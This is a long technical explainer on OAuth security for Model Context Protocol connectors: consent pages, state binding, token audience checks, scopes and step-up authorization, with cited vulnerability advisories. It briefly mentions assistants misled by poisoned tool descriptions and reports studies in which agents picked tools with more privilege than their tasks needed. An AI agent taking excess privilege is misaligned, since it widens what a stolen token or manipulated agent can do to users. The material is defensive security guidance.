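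Researchers at the network security company Cato Networks found a related problem in the default settings of the MCP software kit. Waizel, Aviv and colleagues (2025) report in *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft* that version 1.10.1 accepted any redirect address at registration and requests from any website. In their demonstration, a developer who was already signed in visited a hostile page, and the page obtained a token with full access to the developer's code on the hosting service Bitbucket. They also describe how an attacker could use such a token to insert malicious code into a company's software updates, but they did not demonstrate this step.

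Anthropic replied in September 2025 that the finding matched the confused deputy problem in the specification, and that clearer guidance and better defaults were coming. The redirect setting matters more than the one that accepts requests from other websites, because an attacker could still register a hostile client from their own server if those requests were refused.

### Consent for each client, in the same browser

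The remedy begins with a consent page that the connector shows before sending the user to the downstream login. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, the page must name the client, list the permissions the connector will request downstream, and show the redirect address. The connector must record which clients each user has approved, not just that the user has approved one before. It must also prevent other websites from embedding the page and tricking the user into clicking the button.

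Square, the payments company, had a consent page for its connector but was still vulnerable. The connector didn't check that the browser returning from Square's login was the one used to approve the client. An attacker could therefore approve their own client and have a victim complete the sign-in. Obsidian Security found that one click by anyone who had previously authorized the connector was enough to expose merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details.

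To prevent this, the connector has to tie the approval to the browser with a random `state` value. In outline:

```python
# The user has just approved this client on the connector's page
state = random_value()
store(state, client_id, redirect_uri, minutes=10)
set_cookie("__Host-consent", state)
go_to_downstream_login(state)

# A browser returns from the downstream login
if request.state != request.cookies.get("__Host-consent"):
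    reject()
approval = take_once(request.state)   # fails if used or expired
```

In Square's case, the victim's browser would have had no matching cookie, so the connector would have rejected the result. If the connector set the cookie when the page loaded instead of after the approval, a browser could have a valid cookie without anyone having approved anything, which would make the consent page useless.

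The `__Host-` prefix on a cookie's name also matters, because browsers accept a cookie with this prefix only from the exact host that uses it. Without the prefix, an attacker who controls another subdomain of the same company can plant a cookie from their own sign-in in the victim's browser. Obsidian Security demonstrated this attack against the website builder Wix's connector, though it simulated the hijacked subdomain on its own machine.

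The sketch also stores the client's redirect address on the connector's side. Of the 81 servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample that use another company's login, 40 put such routing information in `state`, where anyone who handles the link can change it. Seven servers accepted a changed address.

By late September 2025, companies had fixed the flaws that Obsidian Security reported, but Square's first fix was incomplete. It restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register but did not change existing registrations, so a malicious client that had registered earlier still worked. Operators who tighten registration rules also have to apply them to existing clients.

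A connector that moves to metadata documents still needs this consent page. A hostile client can publish a document on its own domain. If the connector accepts that document and uses a fixed identifier downstream, the user's earlier approval still lets the client through silently.

### Whether to admit unknown clients

Open registration exists so that a user can paste a connector's address into any assistant and have it work, which is much of the value of a common protocol. If every operator admitted only clients it had approved, the largest assistants would work everywhere, but a new assistant, or one written for personal use, would have to apply to each operator.

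When anyone can register an application, the risk falls mostly on users. The consent page is often the only barrier, and Ana has to judge an application that nobody has reviewed. The sign-in page is genuine, so neither checking the domain nor using a passkey (a sign-in key that works only on the genuine site) protects her. hi120ki concludes that neither the user nor the authorization server can fully prevent this kind of phishing.

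At registration, some operators accept only redirect addresses that use localhost, the private address schemes of known desktop applications, or approved domains. Obsidian Security calls this an effective additional defence. It stops attackers from having codes sent to their own websites, but it shuts out new web-based assistants until the operator adds their domains. This may not be much of a burden. Carleton and Parecki observe that there are many more connectors than clients, so an operator's list of trusted clients can be short. With metadata documents, the list can consist of domains, and the developers of those clients don't have to register anywhere.

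A connector that moves money or handles medical records should use such a list. For most other connectors, a compromise that hi120ki proposes for dynamically registered clients seems better, which is to admit unknown clients but never grant them the most sensitive permissions. For example, login.example could let any client read Ana's notes once she has approved the client on a page that shows the destination, but let only clients from approved domains delete them.

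The lower limit should also apply whenever the authorization code goes to a localhost address, even if the `client_id` is on the approved list, because a hostile program may be using that `client_id`. The desktop version of Ana's assistant could not then delete notes until its maker supplied signed statements.

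## Token audience: which service a token is meant for

The `aud` field in Ana's access token identifies its audience, the service the token is for. A connector that ignores this field can give Ana's data to a stranger even if the token is genuine, unexpired and from an issuer the connector trusts.

Suppose the operator of trips.example truthfully lists login.example as the travel planner's authorization server. Ana adds the planner, signs in on the genuine page and approves. Her assistant then sends the new token to trips.example with every call. The operator now holds a working bearer token in Ana's name without having stolen anything.

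| Field | Token for the notes connector | Token for the travel planner |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.example` | The same |
| `sub` | `user-4821` | The same |
| `client_id` | Ana's assistant | The same |
| `exp` | In the future | In the future |
| `scope` | `notes:read` | Can be the same |
| `aud` | `https://notes.example/mcp` | `https://trips.example/mcp` |

The scopes can match because a connector's refusal lists the permissions the client should request, and the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat that list as authoritative for the request. Ana would see the permission on the consent page, but she might not find it odd that a travel planner reads notes.

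*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) calls it a substitution attack when a service receives a token meant for it and presents that token to a different service. Ana's client can't see this happen. Neither can login.example, because the notes connector can verify a signed token without contacting it. The notes connector is therefore the only one that can refuse the token.

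### From the connector's address to the `aud` field

The audience begins as a resource indicator, the `resource` parameter with which a client names the service it wants a token for. IETF's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, also known as RFC 8707, defines the parameter. Its value must be a full web address or similar identifier, without a fragment (the part after a `#`). In MCP it is the connector's own address. Ana's client includes it when it opens the sign-in page and again when it redeems the code (line breaks added, special characters left readable):

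```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=SplxlO...
&code_verifier=dBjftJ...
&client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
&resource=https://trips.example/mcp
```

The sign-in request to login.example specifies which service Ana is approving, and the token request specifies which service the token is for. A client approved for two services can therefore get a separate token for each.

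A hostile connector can't simply substitute another connector's address here, because the client has already compared the `resource` in the connector's metadata with the address it contacted.

Next, login.example writes the audience into the token. Under RFC 8707, it should restrict the token to the service the client named, either by copying the service's address into `aud` or by mapping the address to a more general identifier. If it doesn't recognise the address, it can refuse the request with an `invalid_target` error. The same error covers forbidden combinations of service and scope, so login.example could also use it to refuse to issue `notes:read` for the travel planner.

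The July 2026 rules put duties on the client and the connector:

| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Client | Send `resource` in both requests, even if the authorization server doesn't support it |
| Client | Send a connector only tokens from that connector's authorization server |
| Connector | Accept only tokens issued for it, and answer an invalid or expired token with 401 |
| Connector | Never pass the client's token on to another service |

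The authorization server has no matching duty to act on the `resource` parameter, and Model Context Protocol notes that the parameter protects users only if the server supports it. Even without that support, the connector must check that the token's audience includes it or "otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient.

### Checking a signed token

For a signed token, the notes connector needs five checks before it looks at the tool call. In outline:

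```python
KEYS = {"https://login.example": login_keys}   # set by the operator
MY_ADDRESS = "https://notes.example/mcp"

def verify(token):
    header, unverified = decode(token)

    # 1. Trusted issuer and key
    keys = KEYS.get(unverified.get("iss"))
    if keys is None: reject()
    key = keys.get(header.get("kid"))
    if key is None: reject()

    # 2. Signature
    if header.get("alg") != key.algorithm: reject()
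    claims = check_signature(token, key)       # rejects a bad signature

    # 3. Token type
    if header.get("typ") not in ("at+jwt", "application/at+jwt"): reject()

    # 4. Audience
    aud = claims.get("aud", [])
    if isinstance(aud, str): aud = [aud]
    if MY_ADDRESS not in aud: reject()

    # 5. Expiry
    if now() >= claims["exp"]: reject()

    return claims
```

The connector has to read `iss` before it can verify anything, but it uses it only to look up an entry in the operator's list of trusted issuers.

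The connector checks the signature using the algorithm in its own record of the key, because anyone can edit the token's header. Sheffer and colleagues describe libraries that took the algorithm from the header. Some skipped verification if the header gave the algorithm as `none`, and a blocklist that banned `none` missed `noNE`. Others accepted a switch to a shared-secret method and used the issuer's public key as the secret. The connector also takes the token's fields from the output of the signature check, not from the earlier decoding. Signed tokens have more than one written format, so a program that verifies one reading of a token and extracts fields from another may trust fields that nobody signed.

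The `aud` claim can be a single string or a list, and Python's `in` operator checks for membership in a list but for a substring in a string. Without the line that converts a string to a list, a connector at `https://hosting.example/notes` would accept a token meant for `https://hosting.example/notes-sync`.

The expiry check can allow a minute or two for clocks that disagree. The planner's token passes every check except the fourth, the audience check. A developer who left that check out would see no difference in ordinary testing, because every token they used would have the right audience.

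### Checking an opaque token

If login.example issues opaque tokens, the notes connector has to query it about each one. RFC 7662 defines the method, called token introspection. The connector sends the token along with a credential of its own. For the planner's token it would get back something like this:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
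  "aud": "https://trips.example/mcp",
  "scope": "notes:read",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

Only `active` is required in the reply. If it is `true`, login.example issued the token and the token has neither expired nor been revoked, but the token may not be meant for the connector that sent the request. A connector that checks only `active` therefore accepts the planner's token, so it needs to make the same audience comparison as before, using the reply. It doesn't need to check the signature because the reply comes directly from login.example over HTTPS.

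Since login.example can identify the connector making the request, it could make the comparison itself and return `"active": false` for the planner's token. RFC 7662 permits this, but the connector shouldn't rely on it. If the reply has no `aud`, the connector has no evidence that the token is meant for it and should reject the token.

An opaque token also doesn't show who issued it. If a connector accepts tokens from two login services and guesses the wrong issuer, it will send a working bearer token to an organisation that shouldn't have it. Giving each login service its own connector address removes the need to guess.

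Unlike a signature check, introspection can detect revocation. If Ana revokes the assistant's access, the next query shows it, whereas a signed token keeps passing the connector's checks until it expires. Introspection adds a request to each tool call, so many operators will want to cache replies for a short time. A revoked token can then keep working until the cached reply expires.

### Login services that ignore the `resource` parameter

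Several widely used login services don't read `resource`, or don't by default. Zuplo compares three of them:

| Login service | Treatment of `resource` | What sets the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID, version 2.0 endpoint | The documentation lists no such parameter | The scope, written as `{resource}/.default` |
| Keycloak | It doesn't recognise the parameter | A setting that an administrator attaches to a scope |
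| Auth0 | It reads `audience` instead, unless an administrator changes a setting | The `audience` parameter |

IETF's draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026) points out that an authorization server can replace the requested service with one of its own choosing and still issue a token, so the client may wrongly assume that the token is for the service it named. The draft proposes that the server state in its reply which service the token is for.

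The connector's operator, however, finds out at once, because every legitimate call fails the audience check. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches among the faults developers run into and cites a project in which a mismatched claim blocked requests. Deleting the check is the quickest way to remove the error, but the connector then accepts the planner's token too.

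Setting the audience through a scope, as Entra ID and Keycloak do, fixes legitimate calls but leaves a security gap. If trips.example names `notes:read` in its refusal, Ana's client requests that scope and gives trips.example as the `resource`. A login service that ignores `resource` and derives the audience from the scope then issues a token for notes.example, which the client sends to trips.example. If trips.example forwards the token to the notes connector, the audience check passes because `aud` contains the connector's address. The consent page could still stop this, but a login service that remembers Ana's earlier approval of the assistant may not show one.

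A login service with a single connector still needs token audiences, because any other connector can list that service in its metadata. If the service ignores the `resource` parameter, it can't detect that the client will send the token to an outside connector. A service that reads the parameter can return `invalid_target` for an unrecognized address.

The connector can't close this gap by improving its own checks. Its operator needs either a login service that acts on `resource` or its own authorization server that does so and uses the company login only to identify users. If neither is available, a client can check whether the connector is on the list that some authorization servers publish of connectors they work with.

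### Missing, multiple and shared audiences

The connector should reject a token with no `aud` rather than accept it as valid for every service. The code above does this by treating a missing field as an empty list. Some token libraries compare `aud` only if the developer supplies the expected value, so leaving out that setting skips the audience check without a warning.

A token can also name several services. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under the rules for JSON Web Tokens, a recipient may accept a token if the recipient matches any one of the audiences listed. If a token lists both notes.example and trips.example, each can use it at the other. If it lists ten services, each can use it at the other nine. The token is then only as safe as the least trustworthy service that receives it. Ana's client avoids this by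 requesting a separate token for each connector.

Two connectors can also share one audience string, and then both make the check correctly and it separates nothing. GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes such a flaw in the same framework that had the consent problem. Its sign-in component ignored the `resource` that the client sent and built the audience from a base address that the developer had configured:

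`audience = base address + "/mcp"`

If a hosting company ran the notes connector at `https://hosting.example/notes/mcp` and the planner at `https://hosting.example/trips/mcp`, with `https://hosting.example` as the base address for both, every token would carry the audience `https://hosting.example/mcp`. The planner's operator could then use Ana's token at the notes connector. The flaw affected all versions before 2.14.2 and has a severity of 6.8 out of 10. A reviewer who only confirmed that each connector compared `aud` with an expected value would have missed it.

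The official MCP Registry made a similar mistake with its publishers' tokens. A developer can publish to the registry from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, which gives each job a signed token showing whose repository it runs in. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), the publishing tool always requested this token for the audience `mcp-registry`, whichever registry the developer had chosen, and every registry running the same software accepted that audience. Someone running a test or hostile registry could therefore use a developer's token to publish to the official registry under the developer's verified GitHub name.

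The severity is low, at 2.1 out of 10, because the attack works only if the developer first publishes to the other registry and the attacker uses the token before it expires. Version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026), a fuller advisory, recommends a different audience for each registry.

It is reasonable for services to share an audience value when one operator runs them all and would trust any of them with the others' data. A company might do this for its internal calendar and address book. Sharing becomes a mistake as soon as anyone else can run a service that accepts the same audience value.

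### Trailing slashes and other spellings

If the notes company moves its connector to the root of its domain, some software will write the new address as `https://notes.example` and some as `https://notes.example/`. Both are valid, and Model Context Protocol recommends the form without the slash. But the audience check compares strings, so if login.example writes one form into the token and the connector expects the other, Ana gets a 401 for an otherwise valid token.

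This locks out legitimate users without giving anyone unauthorized access. Loosening the comparison to remove the error is dangerous, because a connector that accepted any audience beginning with `https://notes.example` would also accept `https://notes.example.trips.example/mcp`, an address that the planner's operator can create under trips.example.

The operator should choose one spelling, publish it as `resource` in the connector's metadata, and give the same string to the code that checks tokens. If older tokens carry the other spelling, the connector can check against a list of both complete strings until those tokens expire. Under Model Context Protocol, implementations should tolerate capital letters in the `https` part and the host name, but must not make this allowance for the issuer.

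### Identity tokens sent as access tokens

A client that signs Ana in through OpenID Connect may receive two tokens. The access token is for the connector. The identity token is for the client itself and records who signed in, so its audience is the application:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "exp": 1796119200
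}
```

Developers easily confuse identity tokens with access tokens, since both are signed JSON Web Tokens from the same issuer about the same person. If the assistant sends an identity token to the notes connector, the audience check correctly fails. If a developer then adds the assistant's identifier to the accepted audiences, any service that obtains one of the assistant's identity tokens could use it to open notes, and the token has no scope to limit what it permits.

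The type check is a second way to tell access tokens from identity tokens, and in some systems the only one. If a company registers its web application and its connector under a single identifier, both kinds of token have the same audience. RFC 9068 therefore gives access tokens the type `at+jwt` in their header and requires the recipient to check it. Some login services label both kinds `JWT`, so a connector that relies on one of these services needs to test for another difference, such as a `scope` field that only access tokens contain.

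### The client's own credential can name the wrong audience

Some clients prove their identity to an authorization server with signed statements, which also have an `aud` field. In 2025, Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele, of the University of Stuttgart, described audience injection attacks, in which a hostile authorization server influences what the client writes in that field. In *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication*, Jones, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report that the three researchers found the flaw while analysing a draft of OpenID Federation, another sign-in standard, and disclosed it to the IETF's OAuth group in January 2025.

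The older standards allowed a client to identify the authorization server by its token address. The server publishes that address in its own metadata, and the client cannot confirm that the address belongs to the server. If the authorization server at trips.example lists the token address of login.example as its own, the client signs a statement that is valid at login.example and sends it to trips.example. The operator of trips.example can then pose as the client at login.example, which may be enough to get tokens in the client's own name or to receive the token when a user approves the genuine application.

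The attack works only if the client uses the same key and client ID at both servers and identifies itself somewhere other than the token address, such as where it revokes tokens. A request to the token address would go straight to login.example. Würtele and colleagues warn that a hostile server can arrange the matching client ID, since client IDs aren't secret. With client ID metadata documents, it doesn't have to, because a client uses one ID, and normally one set of keys, everywhere. Ana's assistant signs no statements, so the attack doesn't affect it, but an assistant that runs on its maker's servers and signs them could be exposed.

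Jones and colleagues' update allows only one audience in these statements, the authorization server's issuer. A client can validate the issuer but not the token address. The server must reject a statement that names a different audience or lists additional ones. The IESG, which gives final approval to IETF standards, has approved the update, and it was in the publication queue in May 2026.

The change can cause problems during upgrades. Jones and colleagues expect updated clients to work with both old and new servers, but older clients may fail at servers that enforce the new rule. They therefore advise updating clients before the servers or at the same time. Würtele and colleagues are less optimistic, because some existing servers accept only their token address as the audience. A client that must work with such a server should use a separate key for each authorization server, so that a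 statement signed for one is not valid at another.

### API keys have no audience

An API key is typically a random string that a service looks up in its own records. It has no `aud` field, so a connector that receives one can't tell which service it was meant for. Yet static keys and tokens are nearly as common as OAuth on the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, often in setups with one user or a manual installation.

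Suppose both of Ana's connectors ask for her files.example key and use it to identify her. The travel planner can then send her key to the notes connector, which can't tell that she gave it to someone else. The planner can also use the key directly at files.example. The notes connector and files.example would both reject a token for trips.example if they checked its audience.

Ana can limit the damage by creating a separate key for each connector, with the fewest permissions that files.example offers. If one key leaks, she can revoke it without disturbing the other connectors, and the logs at files.example may show which one leaked. But separate keys don't prevent misuse, because files.example still accepts each one from any sender.

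A connector's operator can do better by issuing its own keys and recording which connector and user each one belongs to. This record replaces the missing audience field if the connector checks it on every request and no other service accepts the same keys.

### How often connectors skip the check

No published measurement shows how many MCP connectors accept tokens meant for another service. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this. The FastMCP and registry advisories show that the mistake occurs in real software, including software from MCP's maintainers, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. WorkOS reports that many implementations omit the check but gives no count.

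PolicyLayer, a vendor, writes that no public incident has involved a named victim who lost data this way. This offers little reassurance because misusing a token leaves few traces. The notes connector's log would show a call by Ana through her usual assistant, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address.

Measuring the problem would require accounts at two connectors that share a login service, with the researcher presenting the token from one to the other. Operators can run the test on their own connectors, using a test account and a few tokens from their own login service:

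| Test token | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Issued for this connector | The requested result |
| Issued for a different connector | 401 |
| No `aud` field | 401 |
| Identity token for the same user | 401 |
| Expired token for this connector | 401 |

If the operator runs several connectors on one host, the tests should use a different connector on that host, because that is where a shared audience would show up. Running these tests after every update would also reveal whether someone had turned off the audience check to get rid of an error.

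## Scope: what a token permits

After the notes connector confirms that Ana's token is genuine and meant for it, it must still check whether the token permits the call. The `scope` field is only part of that check, because a scope limits what Ana's assistant may do in her name but doesn't show what Ana herself may do.

### Requested, granted and effective permission

Suppose Ana's employer runs a connector for its shared drive, which has three folders: Travel, Plans and Payroll. Four sets of actions matter when her assistant calls a tool through the connector.

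| Set | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Requested scope | `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:share` |
| Granted scope | `files:read` and `files:write` |
| User permission | Ana may read files in Travel and do nothing else |
| Tool capability | The code behind `delete_file` can delete any file on the drive |

If each action is a pair of an operation and a folder, the sets look like this:

```
G (granted)     = {read, write} × {Travel, Plans, Payroll}
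U (user)        = {(read, Travel)}
T (delete_file) = {delete} × {Travel, Plans, Payroll}
```

The connector also needs its own rule, R, for each tool. The company may have to keep its payroll records, for example, so R for `delete_file` covers only Travel and Plans. A call should succeed only if all three limits allow it:

`allowed(tool) = G ∩ U ∩ R(tool)`

G ∩ U contains one action, reading files in Travel, so the result is that action for `read_file` and empty for `delete_file`. The formula leaves out the requested scope because an authorization server may grant less than the client requested, and only the granted scope reaches the connector.

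Scope names have no fixed meaning, so the operator has to decide whether deleting a file counts as writing to it. If it does, the token covers deletion too, and everything depends on whether the connector checks Ana's own rights:

| What the connector checks | Can Ana's assistant delete a file in Plans? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Scope, with deletion covered by `files:write` | Yes |
| Scope, with deletion under a separate `files:delete` | No |
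| Scope and Ana's own rights | No |

The separate scope helps only until Ana approves `files:delete`. After that, a connector without the user check would let her assistant delete files she isn't allowed to open. Model Context Protocol lists among the common mistakes treating a token's scopes as sufficient, without authorization logic on the server.

A program that runs without a user has no user permissions to limit what it can reach. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Permissions* that Microsoft 365 has separate types of permission for applications with and without a signed-in user. With a delegated permission, an application can reach only what the signed-in user can reach. An application permission works without any user and can cover a whole organisation, so it usually needs an administrator's consent. A connector that serves unattended programs has to use its own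 record of what each program may access in place of a user's permissions.

### How a client chooses what to request

Ana's client picks its scopes in a fixed order under the Model Context Protocol rules:

1. If the connector's 401 response includes a `scope` value, the client requests those scopes.
2. If not, it requests every scope that the connector's metadata lists under `scopes_supported`.
3. If that list is missing too, it leaves the `scope` parameter out, and login.example applies its own default or refuses.

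The scopes in a connector's 401 response need not match `scopes_supported` and can include ones it omits. The client must not infer anything from the difference. If login.example offers `offline_access`, the client may add it to request a refresh token. Connectors shouldn't name `offline_access`, because no tool call depends on it.

If Ana later asks the assistant to correct a note, her token lacks the scope for editing. The connector should refuse like this:

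```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="notes:write",
  resource_metadata="https://notes.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Editing a note requires write permission"
```

The client then asks login.example again, this time for a larger scope, `scope=notes:read notes:write`, and repeats the edit with the new token. This is called step-up authorization. If an operation needs several scopes, the connector should name them all at once, since otherwise Ana has to approve them one page at a time. The client should stop retrying after a few failures.

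A connector should use `insufficient_scope` only when more consent would help. If Ana has no right to edit a colleague's notebook, login.example can't give her that right, and a refusal that names a scope would send her through repeated sign-ins without gaining access.

### Keeping the scopes already granted

Step-up entered MCP in November 2025, and that revision left it unclear whether a client should add the new scope to its old ones or replace them. Ahmet Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, ran into the consequences with a connector that used a separate scope for each kind of tool. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes how the browser opened for consent again and again:

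| Scope in the token | Call | Connector's response |
|---|---|---|
| `employees:read` | `get_employees` | Result |
| `employees:read` | `update_employee_mood` | 403, needs `employees:write` |
| `employees:write` | Any call that reads employees | 403, needs `employees:read` |
| `employees:read` | `update_employee_mood` | 403, needs `employees:write` |

The official TypeScript SDK overwrote the stored scope each time. The November 2025 rules relied on the connector to prevent this by repeating the scopes the client already had. Soormally objected that this required the connector to inspect each caller's current token and departed from RFC 6750, the bearer token standard, in which the `scope` value describes the resource that the client requested.

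The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the client responsible for combining scopes. The connector names the scopes an operation needs, and the client adds them to earlier ones. The rules are inconsistent about which earlier scopes to include, since one passage refers to scopes "previously granted" and the step-up procedure refers to scopes "previously requested". If Ana grants `notes:write` but refuses `notes:delete`, a client that follows the second wording will ask her for `notes:delete` again at the next step-up. Client developers should keep a record of recent refusals, as the security guidance also recommends.

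The step-up procedure adds new scopes to those already granted and has no step for removing them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this builds up unneeded permissions within a task, using 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight steps, each within one Google service. A program that took the narrowest sufficient scope at every step ended up with the smallest sufficient set for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases. So step-up adds little unneeded permission over a single task. But Ana may use the same connector for a year, and the edit permission she approved in January will still be in her assistant's scope in December unless the client periodically starts afresh.

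Support in clients and connectors has been patchy. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in February that the code editor Cursor offered no way to approve an extra scope, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that the idea sounded reasonable but that it was hard to find a connector to test it with, since the ones they used all granted the same permissions as the user's account.

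GitHub's connector is an exception. According to GitHub (2026), if the user signed in through OAuth, it requests extra scopes when a call needs them. For an older type of access token, it reads the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools they don't cover. Hiding a tool keeps the model from making calls that would fail, but a caller can still call it by name, so the service must also check the scope on each call.

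### Who writes the request

Ana's assistant can't tell whether an unfamiliar connector's search needs `notes:read` or `notes:admin`, so it requests the scopes the connector names. A fair objection is that the connector being validated chooses those scopes, and that a long list of them on the consent page reflects what the operator wants more than what Ana's task needs.

The Model Context Protocol guidance acknowledges that general-purpose clients lack this knowledge. It relies on the authorization server and the user to decide at the consent stage, and recommends that `scopes_supported` contain only what basic functions need.

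The objection is weaker in one respect, because the notes connector's operator gains nothing by persuading Ana to grant `notes:delete`. The token limits what the assistant can do, but the connector already has the notes and could delete them without a token. The operator can gain power over another service, however, if the login service derives the audience from the scope or if the connector asks for permissions at a downstream service.

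An overlong scope list ordinarily benefits people who steal the token or manipulate the assistant that uses it. Someone who finds the token in a log can do everything it permits, and so can an assistant misled by a poisoned tool description. The guidance describes an operator that publishes every scope and a client that requests them all, so that a stolen token gives access to files, databases and administrative functions. It adds that revoking such a token interrupts all of the user's work at once. An honest operator can publish an overlong list out of haste, and no component of MCP checks that the list is short.

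The evidence for the user's part in the defence is mixed, but people do react to the breadth of a permission request. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) showed 100 participants conventional and narrower requests, and the participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse the narrower ones. Operators who request less access may therefore gain more users.

But short lists mean more prompts, and people stop reading prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of consent in MCP, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who has clicked "yes" thirty times is less likely to notice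 a harmful request. These prompts are about single actions, and a sign-in page may get more attention because it appears less often.

Operators can reduce the conflict by grouping operations into scopes according to the harm they could do. The notes connector could put searching and reading into one scope that Ana approves at the start, editing into another, and deleting and sharing into a third that few users will need. The guidance also allows a connector to include scopes that are commonly used together.

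The authorization server is the stronger half of the defence because its operator can set a limit that no connector can raise. In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its recommended settings so that an administrator, rather than each user, has to approve a third-party application. An administrator can spend more time on the decision than Ana would, but needs to know what the application will request. Longo and colleagues identified 8,232 applications in Microsoft's marketplace and, even after adding other sources, could assemble both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069.

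### How much more than they need

Several studies have tried to measure excess permission, and they measure quite different things. The hard part is establishing what an application needs.

Li and colleagues installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace marketplace and compared the permissions each requested with those it appeared to need from its description. Fifty of them (81%) requested more than they needed. Two researchers labelled the needs independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but a description may leave out a feature that uses the extra access. The marketplace is only part of the cause, because Li and colleagues found that the available scopes were often too coarse for a careful developer to request less.

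Longo and colleagues compared each Microsoft 365 application's permissions with those of applications that do similar work, without judging which permissions it needed. They sorted the 1,069 applications into 24 topics and ran three anomaly detectors within each. All three detectors flagged 139 applications (13%). This figure can't be read as the share of applications with excessive permissions, because an application could also be flagged for having too few, and none stands out if its whole category asks for too much.

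The evidence on MCP itself is more about what applications can access than about whether they have more access than they need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used the network, 1,237 used system resources, 613 used files and 25 used memory directly. Many connectors need these resources to work, so none of these numbers is alarming by itself.

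More seriously, many connectors have no scope to check. Of the 414 servers that *Exposed by Design* audited, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a higher share than in the larger sample that Zhou and colleagues collected. In its wider pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools for running system commands that required no credential. It identified these tools partly by name and description, so some may do less than their descriptions suggest.

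Agents add to the problem by choosing tools with more privilege than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives an agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Human reviewers discarded every scenario in which the lower-privilege tools couldn't do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites the finding that 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time across 544 scenarios.

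Xu got a much better result from a different test, in which six leading models saw a list of sufficient grants and were told to take the one that added the least authority. Of their 1,708 choices, 99.0% were grants that couldn't be cut down further. The two tests used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that models can pick a narrow permission when told to and often don't otherwise. A host's developers could therefore put the instruction in every prompt, which is easy to do but doesn't guarantee a narrow choice.

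Xu's main finding is that "the least permission" may not exist. Two Google scopes can each authorise reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Services it reaches | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Neither grant contains the other, so which one is smaller depends on whether the user is more worried about exposure or damage. Xu infers the last column from the type of web request, which may explain why a "read-only" scope scores 61. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks Xu built from Microsoft's permission tables had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of those built from Google's. These tasks follow the structure of the tables, and nobody knows how often real agents face such a choice.

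Xu proposes that whoever approves a grant should see the alternatives. MCP's refusal header can't list alternatives, because a client must treat every scope in it as required. The connector's operator picks one of the options, and Ana isn't told that there was another.

### This file, this amount, this recipient

A scope covers a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a token that lets an agent make transfers but can't limit the agent to sending Bob $100. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope covers every repository the user can reach, including private ones. Li and colleagues write that a travel application that wants flight confirmations from Gmail has to request access to all of the user's email.

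*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels for limiting an agent: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments that tool receives, how much data comes back, and what a second agent inherits. Ordinary scopes mainly limit the tools, although most of the harm in a bad transfer comes from the arguments.

Rich authorization requests, which RFC 9396 defines, add the arguments to the request. The client sends a structured field called `authorization_details`. If Ana asks her assistant to pay Ben back through her bank's connector, the field could look like this:

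```json
[{
  "type": "payment",
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/mcp"],
  "actions": ["transfer"],
  "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "100.00" },
  "recipient_account": "BEN-ACCOUNT-0417"
}]
```

Only the `type` field is required, and each service defines what its types contain. The authorization server shows Ana the amount and the account on the consent page and ties the approved details to the token. When the assistant calls the transfer tool, the connector compares the arguments with those details and refuses the call if the amount or account differs. It must also record the completed payment, or the same token would permit a second transfer of €100 until it expired.

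The method has considerable drawbacks. Ana has to approve every payment, and *Beyond OAuth* argues that the method therefore amounts to confirming every step. Service providers have to change their interfaces while keeping old applications working, and Li and colleagues point out that needs vary too much for a provider to foresee them all. For example, one application may need receipts and another travel bookings. MCP's authorization rules also don't build on RFC 9396. An MCP client can handle a missing scope but not a missing `payment` detail, so a bank would need an agreement with each assistant's maker.

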